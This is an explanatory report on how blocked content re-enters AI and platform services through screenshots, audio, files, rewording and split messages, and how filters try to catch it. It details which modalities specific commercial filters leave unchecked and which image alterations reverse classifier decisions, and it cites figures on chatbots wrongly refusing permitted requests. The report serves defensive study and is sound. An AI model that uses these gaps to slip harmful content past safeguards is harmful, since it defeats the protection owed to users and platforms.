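# How blocked content gets back in through images, files and rewording, and how filters try to catch it

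## What a filter decides on, and why changing the form can change the decision

Content moderation means sorting material into what a service will carry and what it will block. The material may be whatever people send one another on a forum or mail server, or users' requests and the model's answers on an AI service. There is too much of it for people to read. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that its automatic checks handle trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Most of the sorting is therefore done by programs called filters, which label each item allowed or blocked.

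When a filter blocks a message, the sender can try again with a screenshot of the words, an audio recording, a document or a different phrasing. This is called re-entry, and it works whenever the filter labels the new form differently from the old one. That depends on what the filter examines, which is nearly always narrower than the meaning of the message.

### One message, several checks

An AI service typically runs a message through an input filter, then the model, which may refuse it, and then runs the answer through an output filter. It may also review the account later. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the order of checks for an image generator. First, a language model compares the request with the policy and refuses it if the two conflict. If the language model doesn't refuse, a monitoring model that handles both text and images checks everything the user has typed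 or attached, and can block the request. The same monitor checks the finished picture before the user gets it. For biological risks, automated systems and human reviewers later go through conversations offline, and OpenAI suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

A model's own refusal is not a filter, because a filter is a separate program and the model refuses because its developers trained it to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for a model with strong hacking abilities, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection as separate layers. A filter's result can also lead to something between allowing and blocking a request. For instance, when a classifier flags a possible attempt to produce spam, Anthropic can steer Claude's answer by adding to its standing instructions.

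OpenAI tested its image system end to end with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. With the Sunburst model, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have shown the user a forbidden picture. These rates come from a fixed set of hostile prompts, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users see forbidden pictures.

Each of these stages receives a representation of a message rather than its meaning. The typed word "tomato" reaches a computer as six character codes. A screenshot of the word is a grid of colour values, often many thousands of them, and a recording is a long list of sound measurements. A filter that compares typed words with a list of banned ones can't detect the word in the screenshot, although a person would read the same word in both. Optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns words in an image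 into typed text, can give the filter text to check if the service runs it. A guard model, a filter built from a language model and trained to judge content against a policy, comes closer to the meaning, but it too has learned from the wording of its training examples. Coverage also differs between services. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) lists real-time classifiers for text, images and audio, while Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* exempts what audio models such as Whisper process.

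### Same meaning, same label

Write f(x) for the filter's decision on an item x, and T for a change of form that keeps the meaning, such as turning typed words into a screenshot. The filter is consistent under T when, for every item x,

f(T(x)) = f(x)

The condition only requires two decisions to match, even if both are wrong, so it is easy to test without a list of correct answers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, tested whether moderation software from five large companies gave a toxic text and a picture of that text the same label. In the worst case, every test picture got a different label from its text.

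Rewording typed text can also change a filter's decision. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a small language model paraphrase chatbot answers, kept the paraphrases that the same model rated as equivalent, and ran them through six open guard models. They counted an original as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases got the opposite label. For all six guards, under 1% of the originals confidently labelled safe flipped, compared with between 36% and 75% of those confidently labelled unsafe.

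That asymmetry is a problem for anyone relying on a block, but the high figures need careful interpretation. A sentence counts as flipped if any one of its several paraphrases changes the label, so the figures overstate the chance that a single rewording gets through. Several of them (50%, 60%, 75%) look like they come from small samples. A paraphrase of a nasty sentence may also be less nasty, in which case the new label is right.

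A filter that allows everything is perfectly consistent, so consistency alone does not show that a filter works. Pinneri and Louizos saw a mild version of this problem when they trained the guards to give every paraphrase of an answer the same score. With the plain average as the target score, flips became rare, but the guards drifted towards calling everything safe and lost accuracy on a separate benchmark. A more cautious target still cut flips substantially and raised accuracy by about 2.5% on average, but the gain did not carry over evenly to styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. For the larger Granite Guardian model, flips among answers it had confidently called safe rose from 19% to 27%.

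Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) proved in *LLM Censorship* that a filter can be consistent under every T at once only if it blocks everything or nothing. Suppose a service forbids some answers and permits others. For any forbidden answer and any permitted one, some reversible code turns the first into the second, as when two friends agree that "lovely weather" stands for a banned product name. If the model can write in that code and the user may hold the key, the permitted answer might be the forbidden one in disguise, so a consistent filter has to block it. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted answer, so the filter ends up blocking everything.

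The theorem assumes a filter that examines the answer without knowing the code, so it doesn't justify missing a screenshot, which involves no secret. It does mean that designers have to choose which changes of form to cover. A sensible minimum is those that the model behind the filter, or the person receiving the answer, can easily undo. Giving the filter more context also helps, because the user's request often contains the instructions for a disguise. For this reason, the filter that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built for Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++* judges the answer together with the request. They also found that disguise made the model's answers less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack that disguised requests and answers, and 32.3% under another.

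### Counting the errors

Two rates describe how well a filter holds up. The attack success rate of a change of form T is the share of blocked items that become allowed after T:

attack success rate = (items blocked as x but allowed as T(x)) ÷ (items blocked as x)

The false block rate is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks. It is considered together with the share of harmful items the filter catches, because either number is easy to improve if the other is ignored.

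Imagine a gardening forum that bans the name of a plant food, "Sproutomatic", because its sellers flood the site with advertisements. In one week the word filter blocks 200 typed advertisements, and every sender posts the same text again as a screenshot. Members also post 1,000 harmless pictures that week. The forum has three options (all the numbers are invented):

| What the forum does with pictures | Advertisements that get through as screenshots | Harmless pictures blocked |
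|---|---|---|
| Does not read them | 200 of 200 (100%) | 0 of 1,000 (0%) |
| Runs OCR, then the word filter | 20 of 200 (10%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Bans all pictures | 0 of 200 (0%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |

The 30 harmless pictures that OCR catches might be photos of a shed with a packet of Sproutomatic on the shelf, or screenshots of a moderator's warning about the advertisements. The total ban stops every advertisement but is still inconsistent, because it blocks a harmless remark posted as a picture even though the forum allows the same remark when typed.

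Real systems face the same trade-off. For its 4o image generator, OpenAI (2025) replayed thousands of conversations in which testers had tried to get round the safeguards. With filters alone, 4.5% of the results were unsafe and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. Adding the chat model's own refusals lowered the unsafe share only to 2.9% and more than doubled wrongful refusals, to 14.4%. These tests were deliberately difficult, and ordinary traffic is much easier. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on Anthropic's production traffic, down from 0.38% for the previous generation of the filter, so at most 0.05% of that traffic was wrongly blocked. OpenAI acknowledges that the checks on its Astra model will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. It also applies a stricter limit to accounts it considers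 risky, so the decision can depend on the sender as well as the item.

Published attack success rates are hard to compare because they depend heavily on how successes are counted. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows this, treating an attack much as this report treats T, as a transformation of a base request. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success and one success in 392 tries is enough, the rate is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The number 392 comes from a real comparison, in which one method scored 89% by keeping the best of 392 answers and its rival scored 31% on a single answer each. Similarly, if each screenshot posted to the forum has an independent 10% chance of passing, a seller who posts twenty different ones has an 88% chance of getting at least one through.

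Repeating a request can get it answered even if its form doesn't change. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests 50 times each to an older Meta model, they got at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of them. A fair test of screenshots or paraphrases therefore needs a control in which the tester sends the original again, and it should leave out items that were never blocked. In one set of 160 supposedly forbidden prompts, the models tested answered between 31% and 52% at the first plain request, partly because many of the prompts broke no rule. The judge that scores the answers can also distort the result. In a worked example, two systems with the same true rate of 50% came out at 60% and 46% because the judge made different mistakes on each.

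### Three forms of re-entry

In the simplest case, the same words arrive through another channel, as with the seller's screenshot. A channel is the form in which input reaches the system: typed text, image, audio, video or file. Transcription can recover the original wording so that the existing text filter can check it. The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether the service transcribes the input and how accurately.

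A seller can instead keep the meaning and change the words, writing about "the plant food with the dancing carrot on the box". Transcription doesn't help, because the message is already text. The filter has to identify what the phrase refers to, and a rule broad enough to catch it may also catch a member's complaint about the cartoon carrot. It can also be unclear whether T has kept the meaning, which is rarely in doubt with a screenshot.

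A user can also split a task into pieces, which is called decomposition. Suppose a newspaper's puzzle assistant may help with single clues but must not give away the whole crossword. A reader asks for one clue at a time, each in a new conversation, and fills in the grid at home. The consistency condition doesn't apply here, because x has become thirty separate requests, each of which should be allowed. Glukhov and colleagues call such requests mosaic prompts and argue that they defeat any filter that judges outputs one at a time, however well it understands them. They propose borrowing access controls and user monitoring from computer security. This requires a stateful check, which uses earlier requests or decisions, whereas a stateless check uses only the current request. Anthropic does something similar when it summarizes individual interactions and examines the summaries for misuse that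 is visible only across the whole account.

### Spam in pictures

Email filters faced this problem long before chatbots. By the early 2000s spam filters had become good at recognising misspelt and disguised words, and spammers began to put the text into an attached image, which most mail programs displayed as soon as the recipient opened the message. Graham-Cumming listed the trick in a catalogue of spammers' methods in January 2003, but it stayed marginal for a while. His article *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006) cites figures of 1% of all spam in June 2005 and 16% a year later, and by December 2006 Virus Bulletin's *The medium or the message?* (2006) put the share at 30–40%.

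Volunteers responded by writing add-ons for SpamAssassin, a popular open-source filter, that used OCR to extract the words from attached images and looked for suspicious ones. *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images* (2006) proposed passing the extracted text to a full text classifier. Spammers then made the text harder for software to read. Edge (2006), in *Fighting image spam*, reported as it happened that speckled backgrounds had appeared behind the words and that the developers of one add-on had begun cleaning images before reading them. In the comments below the article, the add-on's inventor said that screenshots were the one class of legitimate image that could trigger a false block. The inventor also thought spammers could obscure the text only so far, because an advertisement has to stay attractive. Graham-Cumming observed this limit in practice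 when spammers tried fonts that people could barely read and soon gave them up.

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, measured how well disguised text in pictures got past SpamAssassin's OCR add-on. They took 1,779 real spam emails and replaced the attached pictures with their own, disguising the text in three ways at increasing strength while keeping it readable to a person. The add-on caught every picture with undisguised text. With the disguises at full strength, it caught about 66% of the pictures for one kind and none for the other two.

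The complete filter did much better. SpamAssassin adds up points from many rules. In its strongest configuration, the rules that checked other evidence, such as blacklisted senders and the rest of the email, still caught 75–90% of the messages when the OCR add-on had failed. On the emails with their original pictures, OCR added only about 6 percentage points to a detection rate already above 80%. Most of the protection came from evidence that redrawing the words did not change.

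Image spam faded after 2007, perhaps because filters improved or because pictures were expensive to send in bulk, but disguised email did not. *VBSF* (2025) deals with emails whose underlying code contains different text from what appears on the screen. Its filter renders each email as an image, as the recipient would see it, then runs OCR and a text classifier on the result.

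## What people do after a message is blocked

The spammers who drew their advertisements as pictures had a good business reason to keep trying. Most people whose message a filter blocks have less at stake. They can drop the subject, complain, leave, send the same words again, reword them or move to another channel. It is hard to find out how many do each, because the companies hold the logs and outsiders mostly see what got through.

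### Rewording in Roblox chat

The closest look at how people reword blocked messages is *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). Roblox is an online games platform popular with children, and its filter replaces the words it rejects with hash marks. The researchers recorded the chat window of four games on public servers during 2024 and 2025 and used OCR to turn the recordings into text. This gave them 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked all or part of 88,273 messages, about 4.3%. The full sample is big for an outside audit but tiny compared with the average of 6.1 billion chat messages that users send each day, according to Roblox (2025).

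To study evasion, the researchers chose users who each had at least seven masked messages. They drew these users from all four games and from three groups based on how often the filter had flagged them. They kept adding users until they found no new evasion techniques, by which point they had read 12,612 messages from 94 people.

The most frequently observed workaround was splitting a message over several lines. A filter that checks each line separately receives fragments that look harmless, while other players see the lines together in the chat window and read them as one sentence. Users also restated the blocked content in a different order or form, which works when the filter has reacted to a particular phrase. Others changed the spelling or replaced letters with symbols. People can still read these messages easily, and a filter can hardly treat every misspelling as suspicious on a platform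 full of children who are still learning to spell.

Code words and abbreviations are even harder to catch, because the replacement may have no link to the banned word outside that conversation. In the cases the researchers read, the neighbouring lines made the meaning plain, but a filter that checks one message at a time can't use them. Some users also probed the filter by trying one variant after another. The hash marks appear at once, so the user learns a little about the filter's limits from each failed attempt. A stateless filter keeps no record of these attempts and judges each variant on its own.

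This is good evidence that the techniques exist and that some people keep trying one after another. It doesn't show what share of blocked users retry, because the 94 users are less than 0.1% of those recorded and the selection rule excluded anyone who hit the filter once and gave up. The study covers only public servers, and people may well behave differently in private ones.

The recordings show the chat after moderation, so the researchers never saw the text under the hash marks and had to infer it from the surrounding lines. This makes it hard to tell evasion from a mistake by the filter. In one case, a player tried to give a first name, the filter masked it, and the player gave it again in a reordered sentence. The researchers count this as a bypass because names are personal information, but most people would also repeat their name if a computer garbled it.

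The filter has changed since the recordings were made. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) describes a new stage that sends uncertain messages to larger models that use more context. The company reports better detection of altered spellings and a twentyfold drop in undetected attempts to share or request personal information, but gives no figure for split messages.

### Whether a block puts people off

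Studies of larger populations suggest that persistent evaders are a minority. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports two experiments on Roblox users aged 13 and over who had broken a rule. Of those suspended for one hour after a first violation in a month, 27% broke a rule again before the 26-day experiment ended, as did 47% of those suspended for one day after a second violation. These cases began with reports from other players rather than filter blocks, and breaking any rule counted as reoffending, so the rates at which people try to get blocked content back in could be quite different.

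Longer suspensions reduced reoffending by 7–8%, with the largest effect on people with no earlier violations. But after the shorter suspensions had ended and while the longer ones were still in force, the longer ones cut reoffending by only 26–33%. A suspension that nobody could get round would have cut it by 100%, so Gleason and colleagues conclude that users were probably switching to other accounts.

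*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) examined 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software scores each comment for violence and incitement. It hides comments that score above one threshold, and above a higher threshold it deletes them and warns their authors. A comment just above a threshold is much like one just below it, so comparing what happens after each comes close to a randomised experiment. Users whose comments Facebook deleted had fewer comments hidden or deleted afterwards. They also posted less, but that effect faded sooner. Hiding a comment had no significant effect, perhaps because Facebook warns authors only when it deletes a comment.

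The outcome counts only the comments Facebook acted on, so someone who had learned to word threats in ways the software missed would look the same as someone who had stopped making them. The same problem affects Roblox's finding that warnings and time-outs reduced the number of filtered messages by 5%. But Roblox also found a 6% fall in penalties that followed abuse reports. Those reports don't depend on the text filter, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

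### Coded wording on social media

When many people face the same filter, the rewordings that work spread and become a shared vocabulary, usually called algospeak (from "algorithm" and "speak"). *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a study of dialect in New Zealand, lists several ways TikTok users form it, including sound-alike phrases, digits or symbols in place of letters, and emoji. *Stronger Together* (2025) distinguishes algospeak from dog whistles, political phrases that appeal to one group without provoking another. A dog whistle is meant to get past human listeners, so it can use ordinary words that no filter has ever blocked.

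The more people disguise a message to get it past a filter, the harder it becomes for readers to understand. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) models this as a trade-off between avoiding detection and being understood. Once most of the intended audience can no longer follow most of the conversation, the paper classes the wording as coded language rather than algospeak. Image spammers had the same problem when they tried fonts that people could barely read.

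The limit matters much less to a small group that doesn't want a wide audience. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes communities that alter banned terms and also communicate through images and sounds that members understand and outsiders don't. Banning more words doesn't block those images and sounds. They are also difficult to list, because an innocent image can quickly acquire a new meaning after an event or trend.

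Many people use coded wording for harmless material. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes creators who use algospeak because they consider the platform's moderation excessive and depend on their videos for income. One of the TikTok phrases in *Language, Place, and Social Media* stands for "LGBT community". A filter that treated every coded phrase as a violation would block these users too.

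### After a chatbot refuses

Good data on chatbots are scarce, and most of what researchers know comes from two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains chats with OpenAI's models by people who got free access in return for letting researchers publish their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a public site that offers many models. Refusals are rare in both, at around 2.5% of sampled responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, according to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025).

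Retrying is very common. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify 26.5% of user messages in WildChat as new attempts at an earlier request with clarification or feedback, and another 4.8% as plain repeats. Under 1% of responses were refusals, so nearly all of these messages must have followed an ordinary answer that the user found lacking. Rephrasing is therefore very weak evidence that someone is trying to get around a refusal.

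*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) grouped 275,635 story requests from WildChat that shared many of the same three-word sequences, to trace how people revised them. Among the requests that could be matched to an earlier version, 94.2% had their closest match in a different conversation. This figure covers every kind of revision, including renaming a character, so it doesn't measure how often people retry in a new conversation after a refusal. Still, it suggests that a safeguard with no memory beyond the current chat would miss many revised requests.

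The method misses requests that the user reworded completely, because it would not group them with the original. The story prompts are also unusual, since 43.5% of them were explicit, compared with 8.5% of WildChat as a whole.

People who try to evade a model may also disguise their first request, using methods they learned in earlier sessions or from other users. A defence that only looks for changed requests after a block would miss these first requests.

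Other users appear to give up. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how many by comparing what users did after a model refused a request with what they did after it answered a nearly identical one. If chance decides which users are refused, the difference is the effect of the refusal. Of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data for a precise estimate, seven showed that a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and six showed no clear effect.

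One of those six, an older GPT-3.5 model, showed the opposite effect, with continuation estimated to be 8 points higher after a refusal. The estimate is very uncertain (from 6 points lower to 22 points higher), but Kireyev attributes it to users who kept retrying the refused request.

Kireyev counts users as staying if they send another message in the same conversation, even to complain or change the subject. Users who open a new chat to try again count as leaving. Many story writers revised their prompts in new chats, so some of the users counted as leaving may have been retrying.

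None of these studies measures how often chatbot users resubmit a refused typed message as a screenshot, recording or file. AI companies could presumably measure this from their logs, but until one of them publishes a figure, any estimate is a guess.

### When the block was a mistake

Many retries come from people whose requests broke no rules. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, analysed 130 Reddit posts and 3,839 comments about moderation in six AI tools. They found many cases of tools correctly blocking malicious requests, which some users welcomed, but also complaints about false blocks for five of the six tools. One user who wanted a portrait found that the image generator rejected the word "headshot", presumably because of its violent meaning.

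Users often got no useful explanation for a block. When a tool blocked one of four pencil sketches of foxes, the user asked ChatGPT why and it replied that it didn't know. Another user complained of having to redo a message ten times to find the words that triggered the filter. Some people stopped using a tool because they feared more warnings, and one waited five months to get an account back after a ban. Gao and colleagues found these users' posts by searching for words like "censor" and "ban", so the sample leans towards annoyed users and can't show how often filters block content by mistake.

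The user who rewrote a message ten times behaved much like the Roblox users who probed the filter. In a log, both appear as a string of similar messages with blocks in between. But someone who replaces "headshot" with "portrait" ends up with a request the policy always allowed, while an evader is still asking for the forbidden thing in different words. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to judge the content of the later request, since the number of attempts is only a hint.

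A clearer refusal might save some honest users trouble, but its benefits are limited. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate answers from an AI system that refused never, occasionally or often. Giving a reason made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. Participants preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. The refusals concerned missing or conflicting information rather than forbidden content, and the researchers did not measure what people did next. An explanation precise enough to help an honest user reword a request would also help someone probing the filter.

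Some services encourage users to try again after a block. Runware, which gives customers access to other firms' AI models, has a help page called *What does a content moderation error mean?* It advises anyone who thinks a block was wrong to adjust the prompt or image to fit the guidelines and resubmit it. One of the Reddit users believed that an image generator counted every blocked attempt towards a ban. A service that did this while also giving Runware's advice would penalise some customers for following its instructions.

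## What filters check in text, images, audio and files

Companies that offer moderation filters publish what each one covers, so a developer can find many gaps by reading the documentation. If a filter doesn't check pictures for insults, for example, a screenshot of an insult can get through every time, and the sender needs no skill. A developer has to run experiments to find unstable decisions, where the filter does check the picture but a small change to it reverses the result.

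### Categories that apply only to text

Developers who build a product on an AI model often use a ready-made filter instead of writing their own. OpenAI offers one free of charge. The developer's program sends it a text, an image or both, and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, along with an overall verdict of flagged or not flagged. This was its coverage in November 2026, with related categories sharing a row:

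| Category | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, including threats | Yes | No | No |
| Hate, including threats | Yes | No | No |
| Advice on illicit acts, violent or not | Yes | No | No |
| Sexual content involving minors | Yes | No | No |
| Self-harm, including intent and instructions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other sexual content | Yes | Yes | No |
| Violence, including graphic violence | Yes | Yes | No |

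The service therefore scores an insult for harassment when it is typed but not when it appears in a screenshot. It may still flag the screenshot for something else, such as a visible injury.

The list of image categories has not grown since the model came out. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) named the same six (three for self-harm, two for violence and one for sexual content) and mentioned work on extending image checks to more categories.

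OpenAI doesn't intend this filter for finding pictures of child abuse, so the row on minors is less alarming than it looks. OpenAI tells developers never to send suspected material to the service, and it offers approved organisations a separate image classifier. Its *CSAM guidance* (child sexual abuse material) recommends human review alongside dedicated tools, such as those that compare uploads with fingerprints of known material. A small company could see the category in its results and wrongly assume that its pictures are being checked.

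### Why a score of 0 can mean "not examined"

According to the guide, an image sent without text scores 0 in the text-only categories, which include hate. That 0 is only a placeholder, whereas a hate score near 0 for a typed message means the model checked the words and found almost no sign of hate. A screenshot of racist abuse sent without text would therefore get the same hate score as a holiday photo.

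The results show whether a low score means that the filter checked the input and found little, or that it didn't check. Each score comes with a list of the input types it applies to. OpenAI's guide *Moderation* (August 2026 version) prints the full results for a single frame from a war film. The violence score is 0.86, the sexual content score is about 0.0000002 and the hate score is about 0.0000003. The list for sexual content contains "image", but the list for hate is empty, which means the filter didn't check the picture for hate. A developer looking only at the scores would conclude that the frame contains neither. Looking for a score of exactly 0 wouldn't reveal the unchecked categories either, because they come back with tiny values.

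A caption can make an unexamined picture look examined. In the sample results of OpenAI's *Create moderation* for a text and an image sent together, the list beside the hate score contains only "text". If someone posted a screenshot of an abusive message with the caption "Good morning, everyone", the hate score would describe the caption, not the screenshot. Because the list isn't empty, a program that only looks for empty lists would treat the picture as examined. A safer rule is to count a picture as examined for a category only if that category's list includes "image", and to send it to another check if not.

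There is less public evidence on how accurate the image checks are. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives accuracy figures for text only, from tests at the model's release. Each score combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the model flags, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment, so it can be weak even in a category with full text coverage.

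All of this concerns a service for outside developers. OpenAI has other checks for its own products, including a monitor for text and images in its image generator and the audio classifiers it lists among its safeguards, so ChatGPT may not have the same gaps as those in the table.

### What happens to an uploaded file

A file can hold text, pictures, charts and tables, and a filter can check only the parts that a program has extracted and passed to it. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes what the company's models receive when developers send them files. For a PDF, OpenAI's software extracts the text and makes an image of each page, and models that can process images receive both. From a Word document or slide deck, the model receives only the text, without the pictures and charts. For a spreadsheet, the software processes up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a computer-written summary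 and information about the column headings.

OpenAI's separate moderation service accepts only text and images, so a developer who wants to check a file with it has to extract the file's text and images first. The filter can miss blocked content if the developer extracts less than the model receives.

Suppose the gardening forum adds a chatbot that answers questions about uploaded documents, and its filter searches the extracted text for "Sproutomatic". A seller uploads an advertisement typed and saved as a PDF, and the filter finds the word. The seller then uploads a scan of the printed page. Scans often contain no text to extract, so the filter has nothing to search, but the chatbot receives the page image and can read it. If the seller pastes the scan into a Word document instead, the filter still misses the word, but under OpenAI's rules for Word files, the chatbot doesn't receive the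 picture either.

The advertisement in the Word document doesn't affect the chatbot, because the model never receives the picture. But other members will see it if they can open the document. The forum therefore has to compare what the filter examines with what each recipient gets. Small decisions elsewhere in the product can change the result. For example, OpenAI advises developers to convert a document to PDF if they want the model to receive its charts. A developer who does this also starts sending the model pictures that a text filter doesn't check.

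Content can enter a conversation without the user uploading it, for example when a model calls a tool such as a web search and uses the results. When OpenAI returns moderation scores along with a model's answer, the check covers what the model sends to the tool and what the tool returns, provided these appear in the conversation. It doesn't cover the tool's name, description or input specification. This omission makes sense because the developer normally writes those, but a product that lets users connect their own tools would need to check the descriptions separately.

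### What other providers cover

The technology can check images for the categories that OpenAI's service leaves out. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a filter for AI applications called Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* lists hate and insults among the categories this filter checks in images. Microsoft's *Harm categories* lists the same four categories for text and images, which are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. When AWS announced its image checks, it said they were meant to help companies that buy text and image filters separately, since these companies may block a harmful description but miss an image of similar content.

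Bedrock Guardrails checks only text by default, and the developer has to turn on image checks. Coverage also depends on the AWS region. The image filter covers six categories in four regions. In eight others, where it was still in preview in July 2026, it covers only four, leaving out criminal misconduct and attempts to override the developer's instructions. AWS's sample code sets those two categories to text only, even though it runs in a region where image checks are available for both, so a developer who copies it unchanged gets image checks for only four categories.

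Some filters also limit how much text they check in an image. Bedrock Guardrails evaluates only the first 100 words. Microsoft's check for images with accompanying text recognises at most 1,000 characters in the image, and only if the developer switches on OCR. That is enough for a meme or a short chat message, but a screenshot of a full page usually holds several hundred words. If an image is animated, Microsoft's check analyses the first frame.

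Google's filter for AI applications, Model Armor, screens PDFs, plain text files, Word documents, slides, spreadsheets and separate images, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. It doesn't screen images inside files, so a photo may be checked when a user uploads it separately but not when the user pastes it into a slide. Model Armor also doesn't support requests that combine text with an image, doesn't decode encoded text, and checks each request without the earlier conversation.

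What Model Armor covers depends on how the customer connects it. A program that calls it directly can send text, documents and images, according to Google Cloud. The ready-made connection to Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for companies, handles text and documents, and all the other ready-made connections handle only text. Third-party software can also narrow a filter's coverage. Bifrost, a gateway that passes traffic between applications and AI models, can forward images to Amazon's filter, Bedrock Guardrails, but doesn't forward file and PDF attachments. Two companies can therefore buy the same filter and have quite different gaps, and an outsider who knows only that a product "uses Model Armor" or "uses Bedrock Guardrails" can't be sure whether the filter checks its screenshots.

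Google's results are clearer than OpenAI's in one respect. The sample in Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* shows separately whether each filter ran and whether it found a match. If a server error or permission problem stops a filter from running, the result is "skipped", according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor v1 API*. A program can then hold the item back until the check works. But these entries describe a whole filter, so if a report has a photo on page three, the filter can presumably run successfully on the text and find no match without examining the photo.

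Mistral, a French AI company, offers a narrower moderation tool, which it says classifies text. Developers can also set it to block requests automatically. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* specifies that this option checks the request before it reaches the model but doesn't check the answer. If a disguised request gets past the filter and the model answers in plain language, the automatic block won't catch the answer.

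Audio has the least coverage. OpenAI's moderation service doesn't classify it, and Model Armor supports neither audio nor video. A filter can check a transcript instead, but the transcript leaves out tone of voice and background sound, so a spoken threat like "Nice garden you have there" can read as a compliment. Some guard models accept audio directly and can avoid this loss. According to OpenAI's 2024 announcement, ElevenLabs, a speech synthesis company, uses the moderation service alongside its own tools to scan what its products generate. Since the service doesn't take audio, ElevenLabs presumably sends it the text to be spoken.

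### How stable the decisions are where a category is covered

A small change to a picture may reverse a filter's decision, even in a category the filter covers for images. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested this in a July 2026 audit, using about 600,000 queries. The audit covered three commercial services that can check images: OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. The results don't apply to Bedrock Guardrails or Model Armor, which are separate products from Rekognition and SafeSearch.

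The main comparison used 1,000 pornographic pictures, because all three services cover pornography. The researchers submitted each original, altered it and submitted it again. One of the alterations was a fixed colour change that leaves the subject easy to recognise. It had very different effects on the three services (the counts in the third column follow from the published percentages):

| Service | Originals judged unsafe, out of 1,000 | Of these, judged safe after the colour change | Share reversed |
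|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 962 | 423 | 43.97% |
| OpenAI moderation | 912 | 74 | 8.11% |
| Google Cloud SafeSearch | 985 | 62 | 6.29% |

The last column is the attack success rate defined earlier, which counts only the pictures that the service first judged unsafe. OpenAI's service allowed 88 of the 1,000 originals, so if it still allowed them after the colour change, the change wasn't the reason. Counting those 88 as successes would double the rate to about 16%. Leaving them out of the successes but dividing by all 1,000 pictures would lower it to 7.4%, because they would count as failed attacks even though the service had never blocked them.

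Alecci and colleagues also relied on each service's own first decision instead of the labels in the image collections. Some of those labels are wrong, and the companies have different standards for what is unsafe. The rate therefore measures how stable a service's decisions are, not how accurate they are. A site owner cares about every pornographic picture that gets through, including those the filter would have missed anyway. If the pictures allowed at first stayed allowed, the total number allowed after the colour change would be 461 of 1,000 for Amazon, 162 for OpenAI and 77 for Google.

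Amazon's result is worse than it may look. Rekognition returns moderation labels instead of a verdict, and the researchers counted a picture as unsafe if it got at least one label, so a reversal means that every label disappeared. For Google, they used a threshold of "likely" or above, and a site with a stricter threshold might see fewer reversals. The comparison also included no harmless pictures, so it can't show whether a service's results were stable because it flags too much.

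Two other fixed colour changes reversed at most 4.17% of the decisions at any of the three services, so the 43.97% is far from typical of recolouring. Changes of adjustable strength reversed more. With a limit on how far the picture could depart from the original, one of them reversed 45.53% of Amazon's unsafe decisions, 31.68% of Google's and 30.37% of OpenAI's. The limit was based on a standard measure of structural similarity, which doesn't establish that a person would find the altered picture equally explicit. With no limit, between 86% and 100% of the pictures that OpenAI's service had flagged got through at some strength, depending on the kind of change. That range is a poor guide to practical risk, because it includes pictures that the alteration may have ruined.

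OpenAI's service was less stable on other material. The colour change that reversed 8.11% of its decisions on pornography reversed 34.66% on a mixed collection of sexual, violent and self-harm pictures, of which it had flagged 704 before the change. Across the changes tested, it was least stable on self-harm. The researchers left out the collection's other categories, such as hate and harassment, because OpenAI's service doesn't check images for them and they didn't want missing coverage to be mistaken for robustness.

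Alecci and colleagues were less careful with a third collection, of hateful memes, where the same change reversed 21.47% of 1,337 unsafe decisions. They treat this as a test of whether the service can combine a picture with the words printed on it, although they submitted the memes as images without a transcript and the service doesn't check images for hate. Its flags must have come from the categories for violence, sexual content or self-harm, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it recognises hateful memes.

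### Scores as signals

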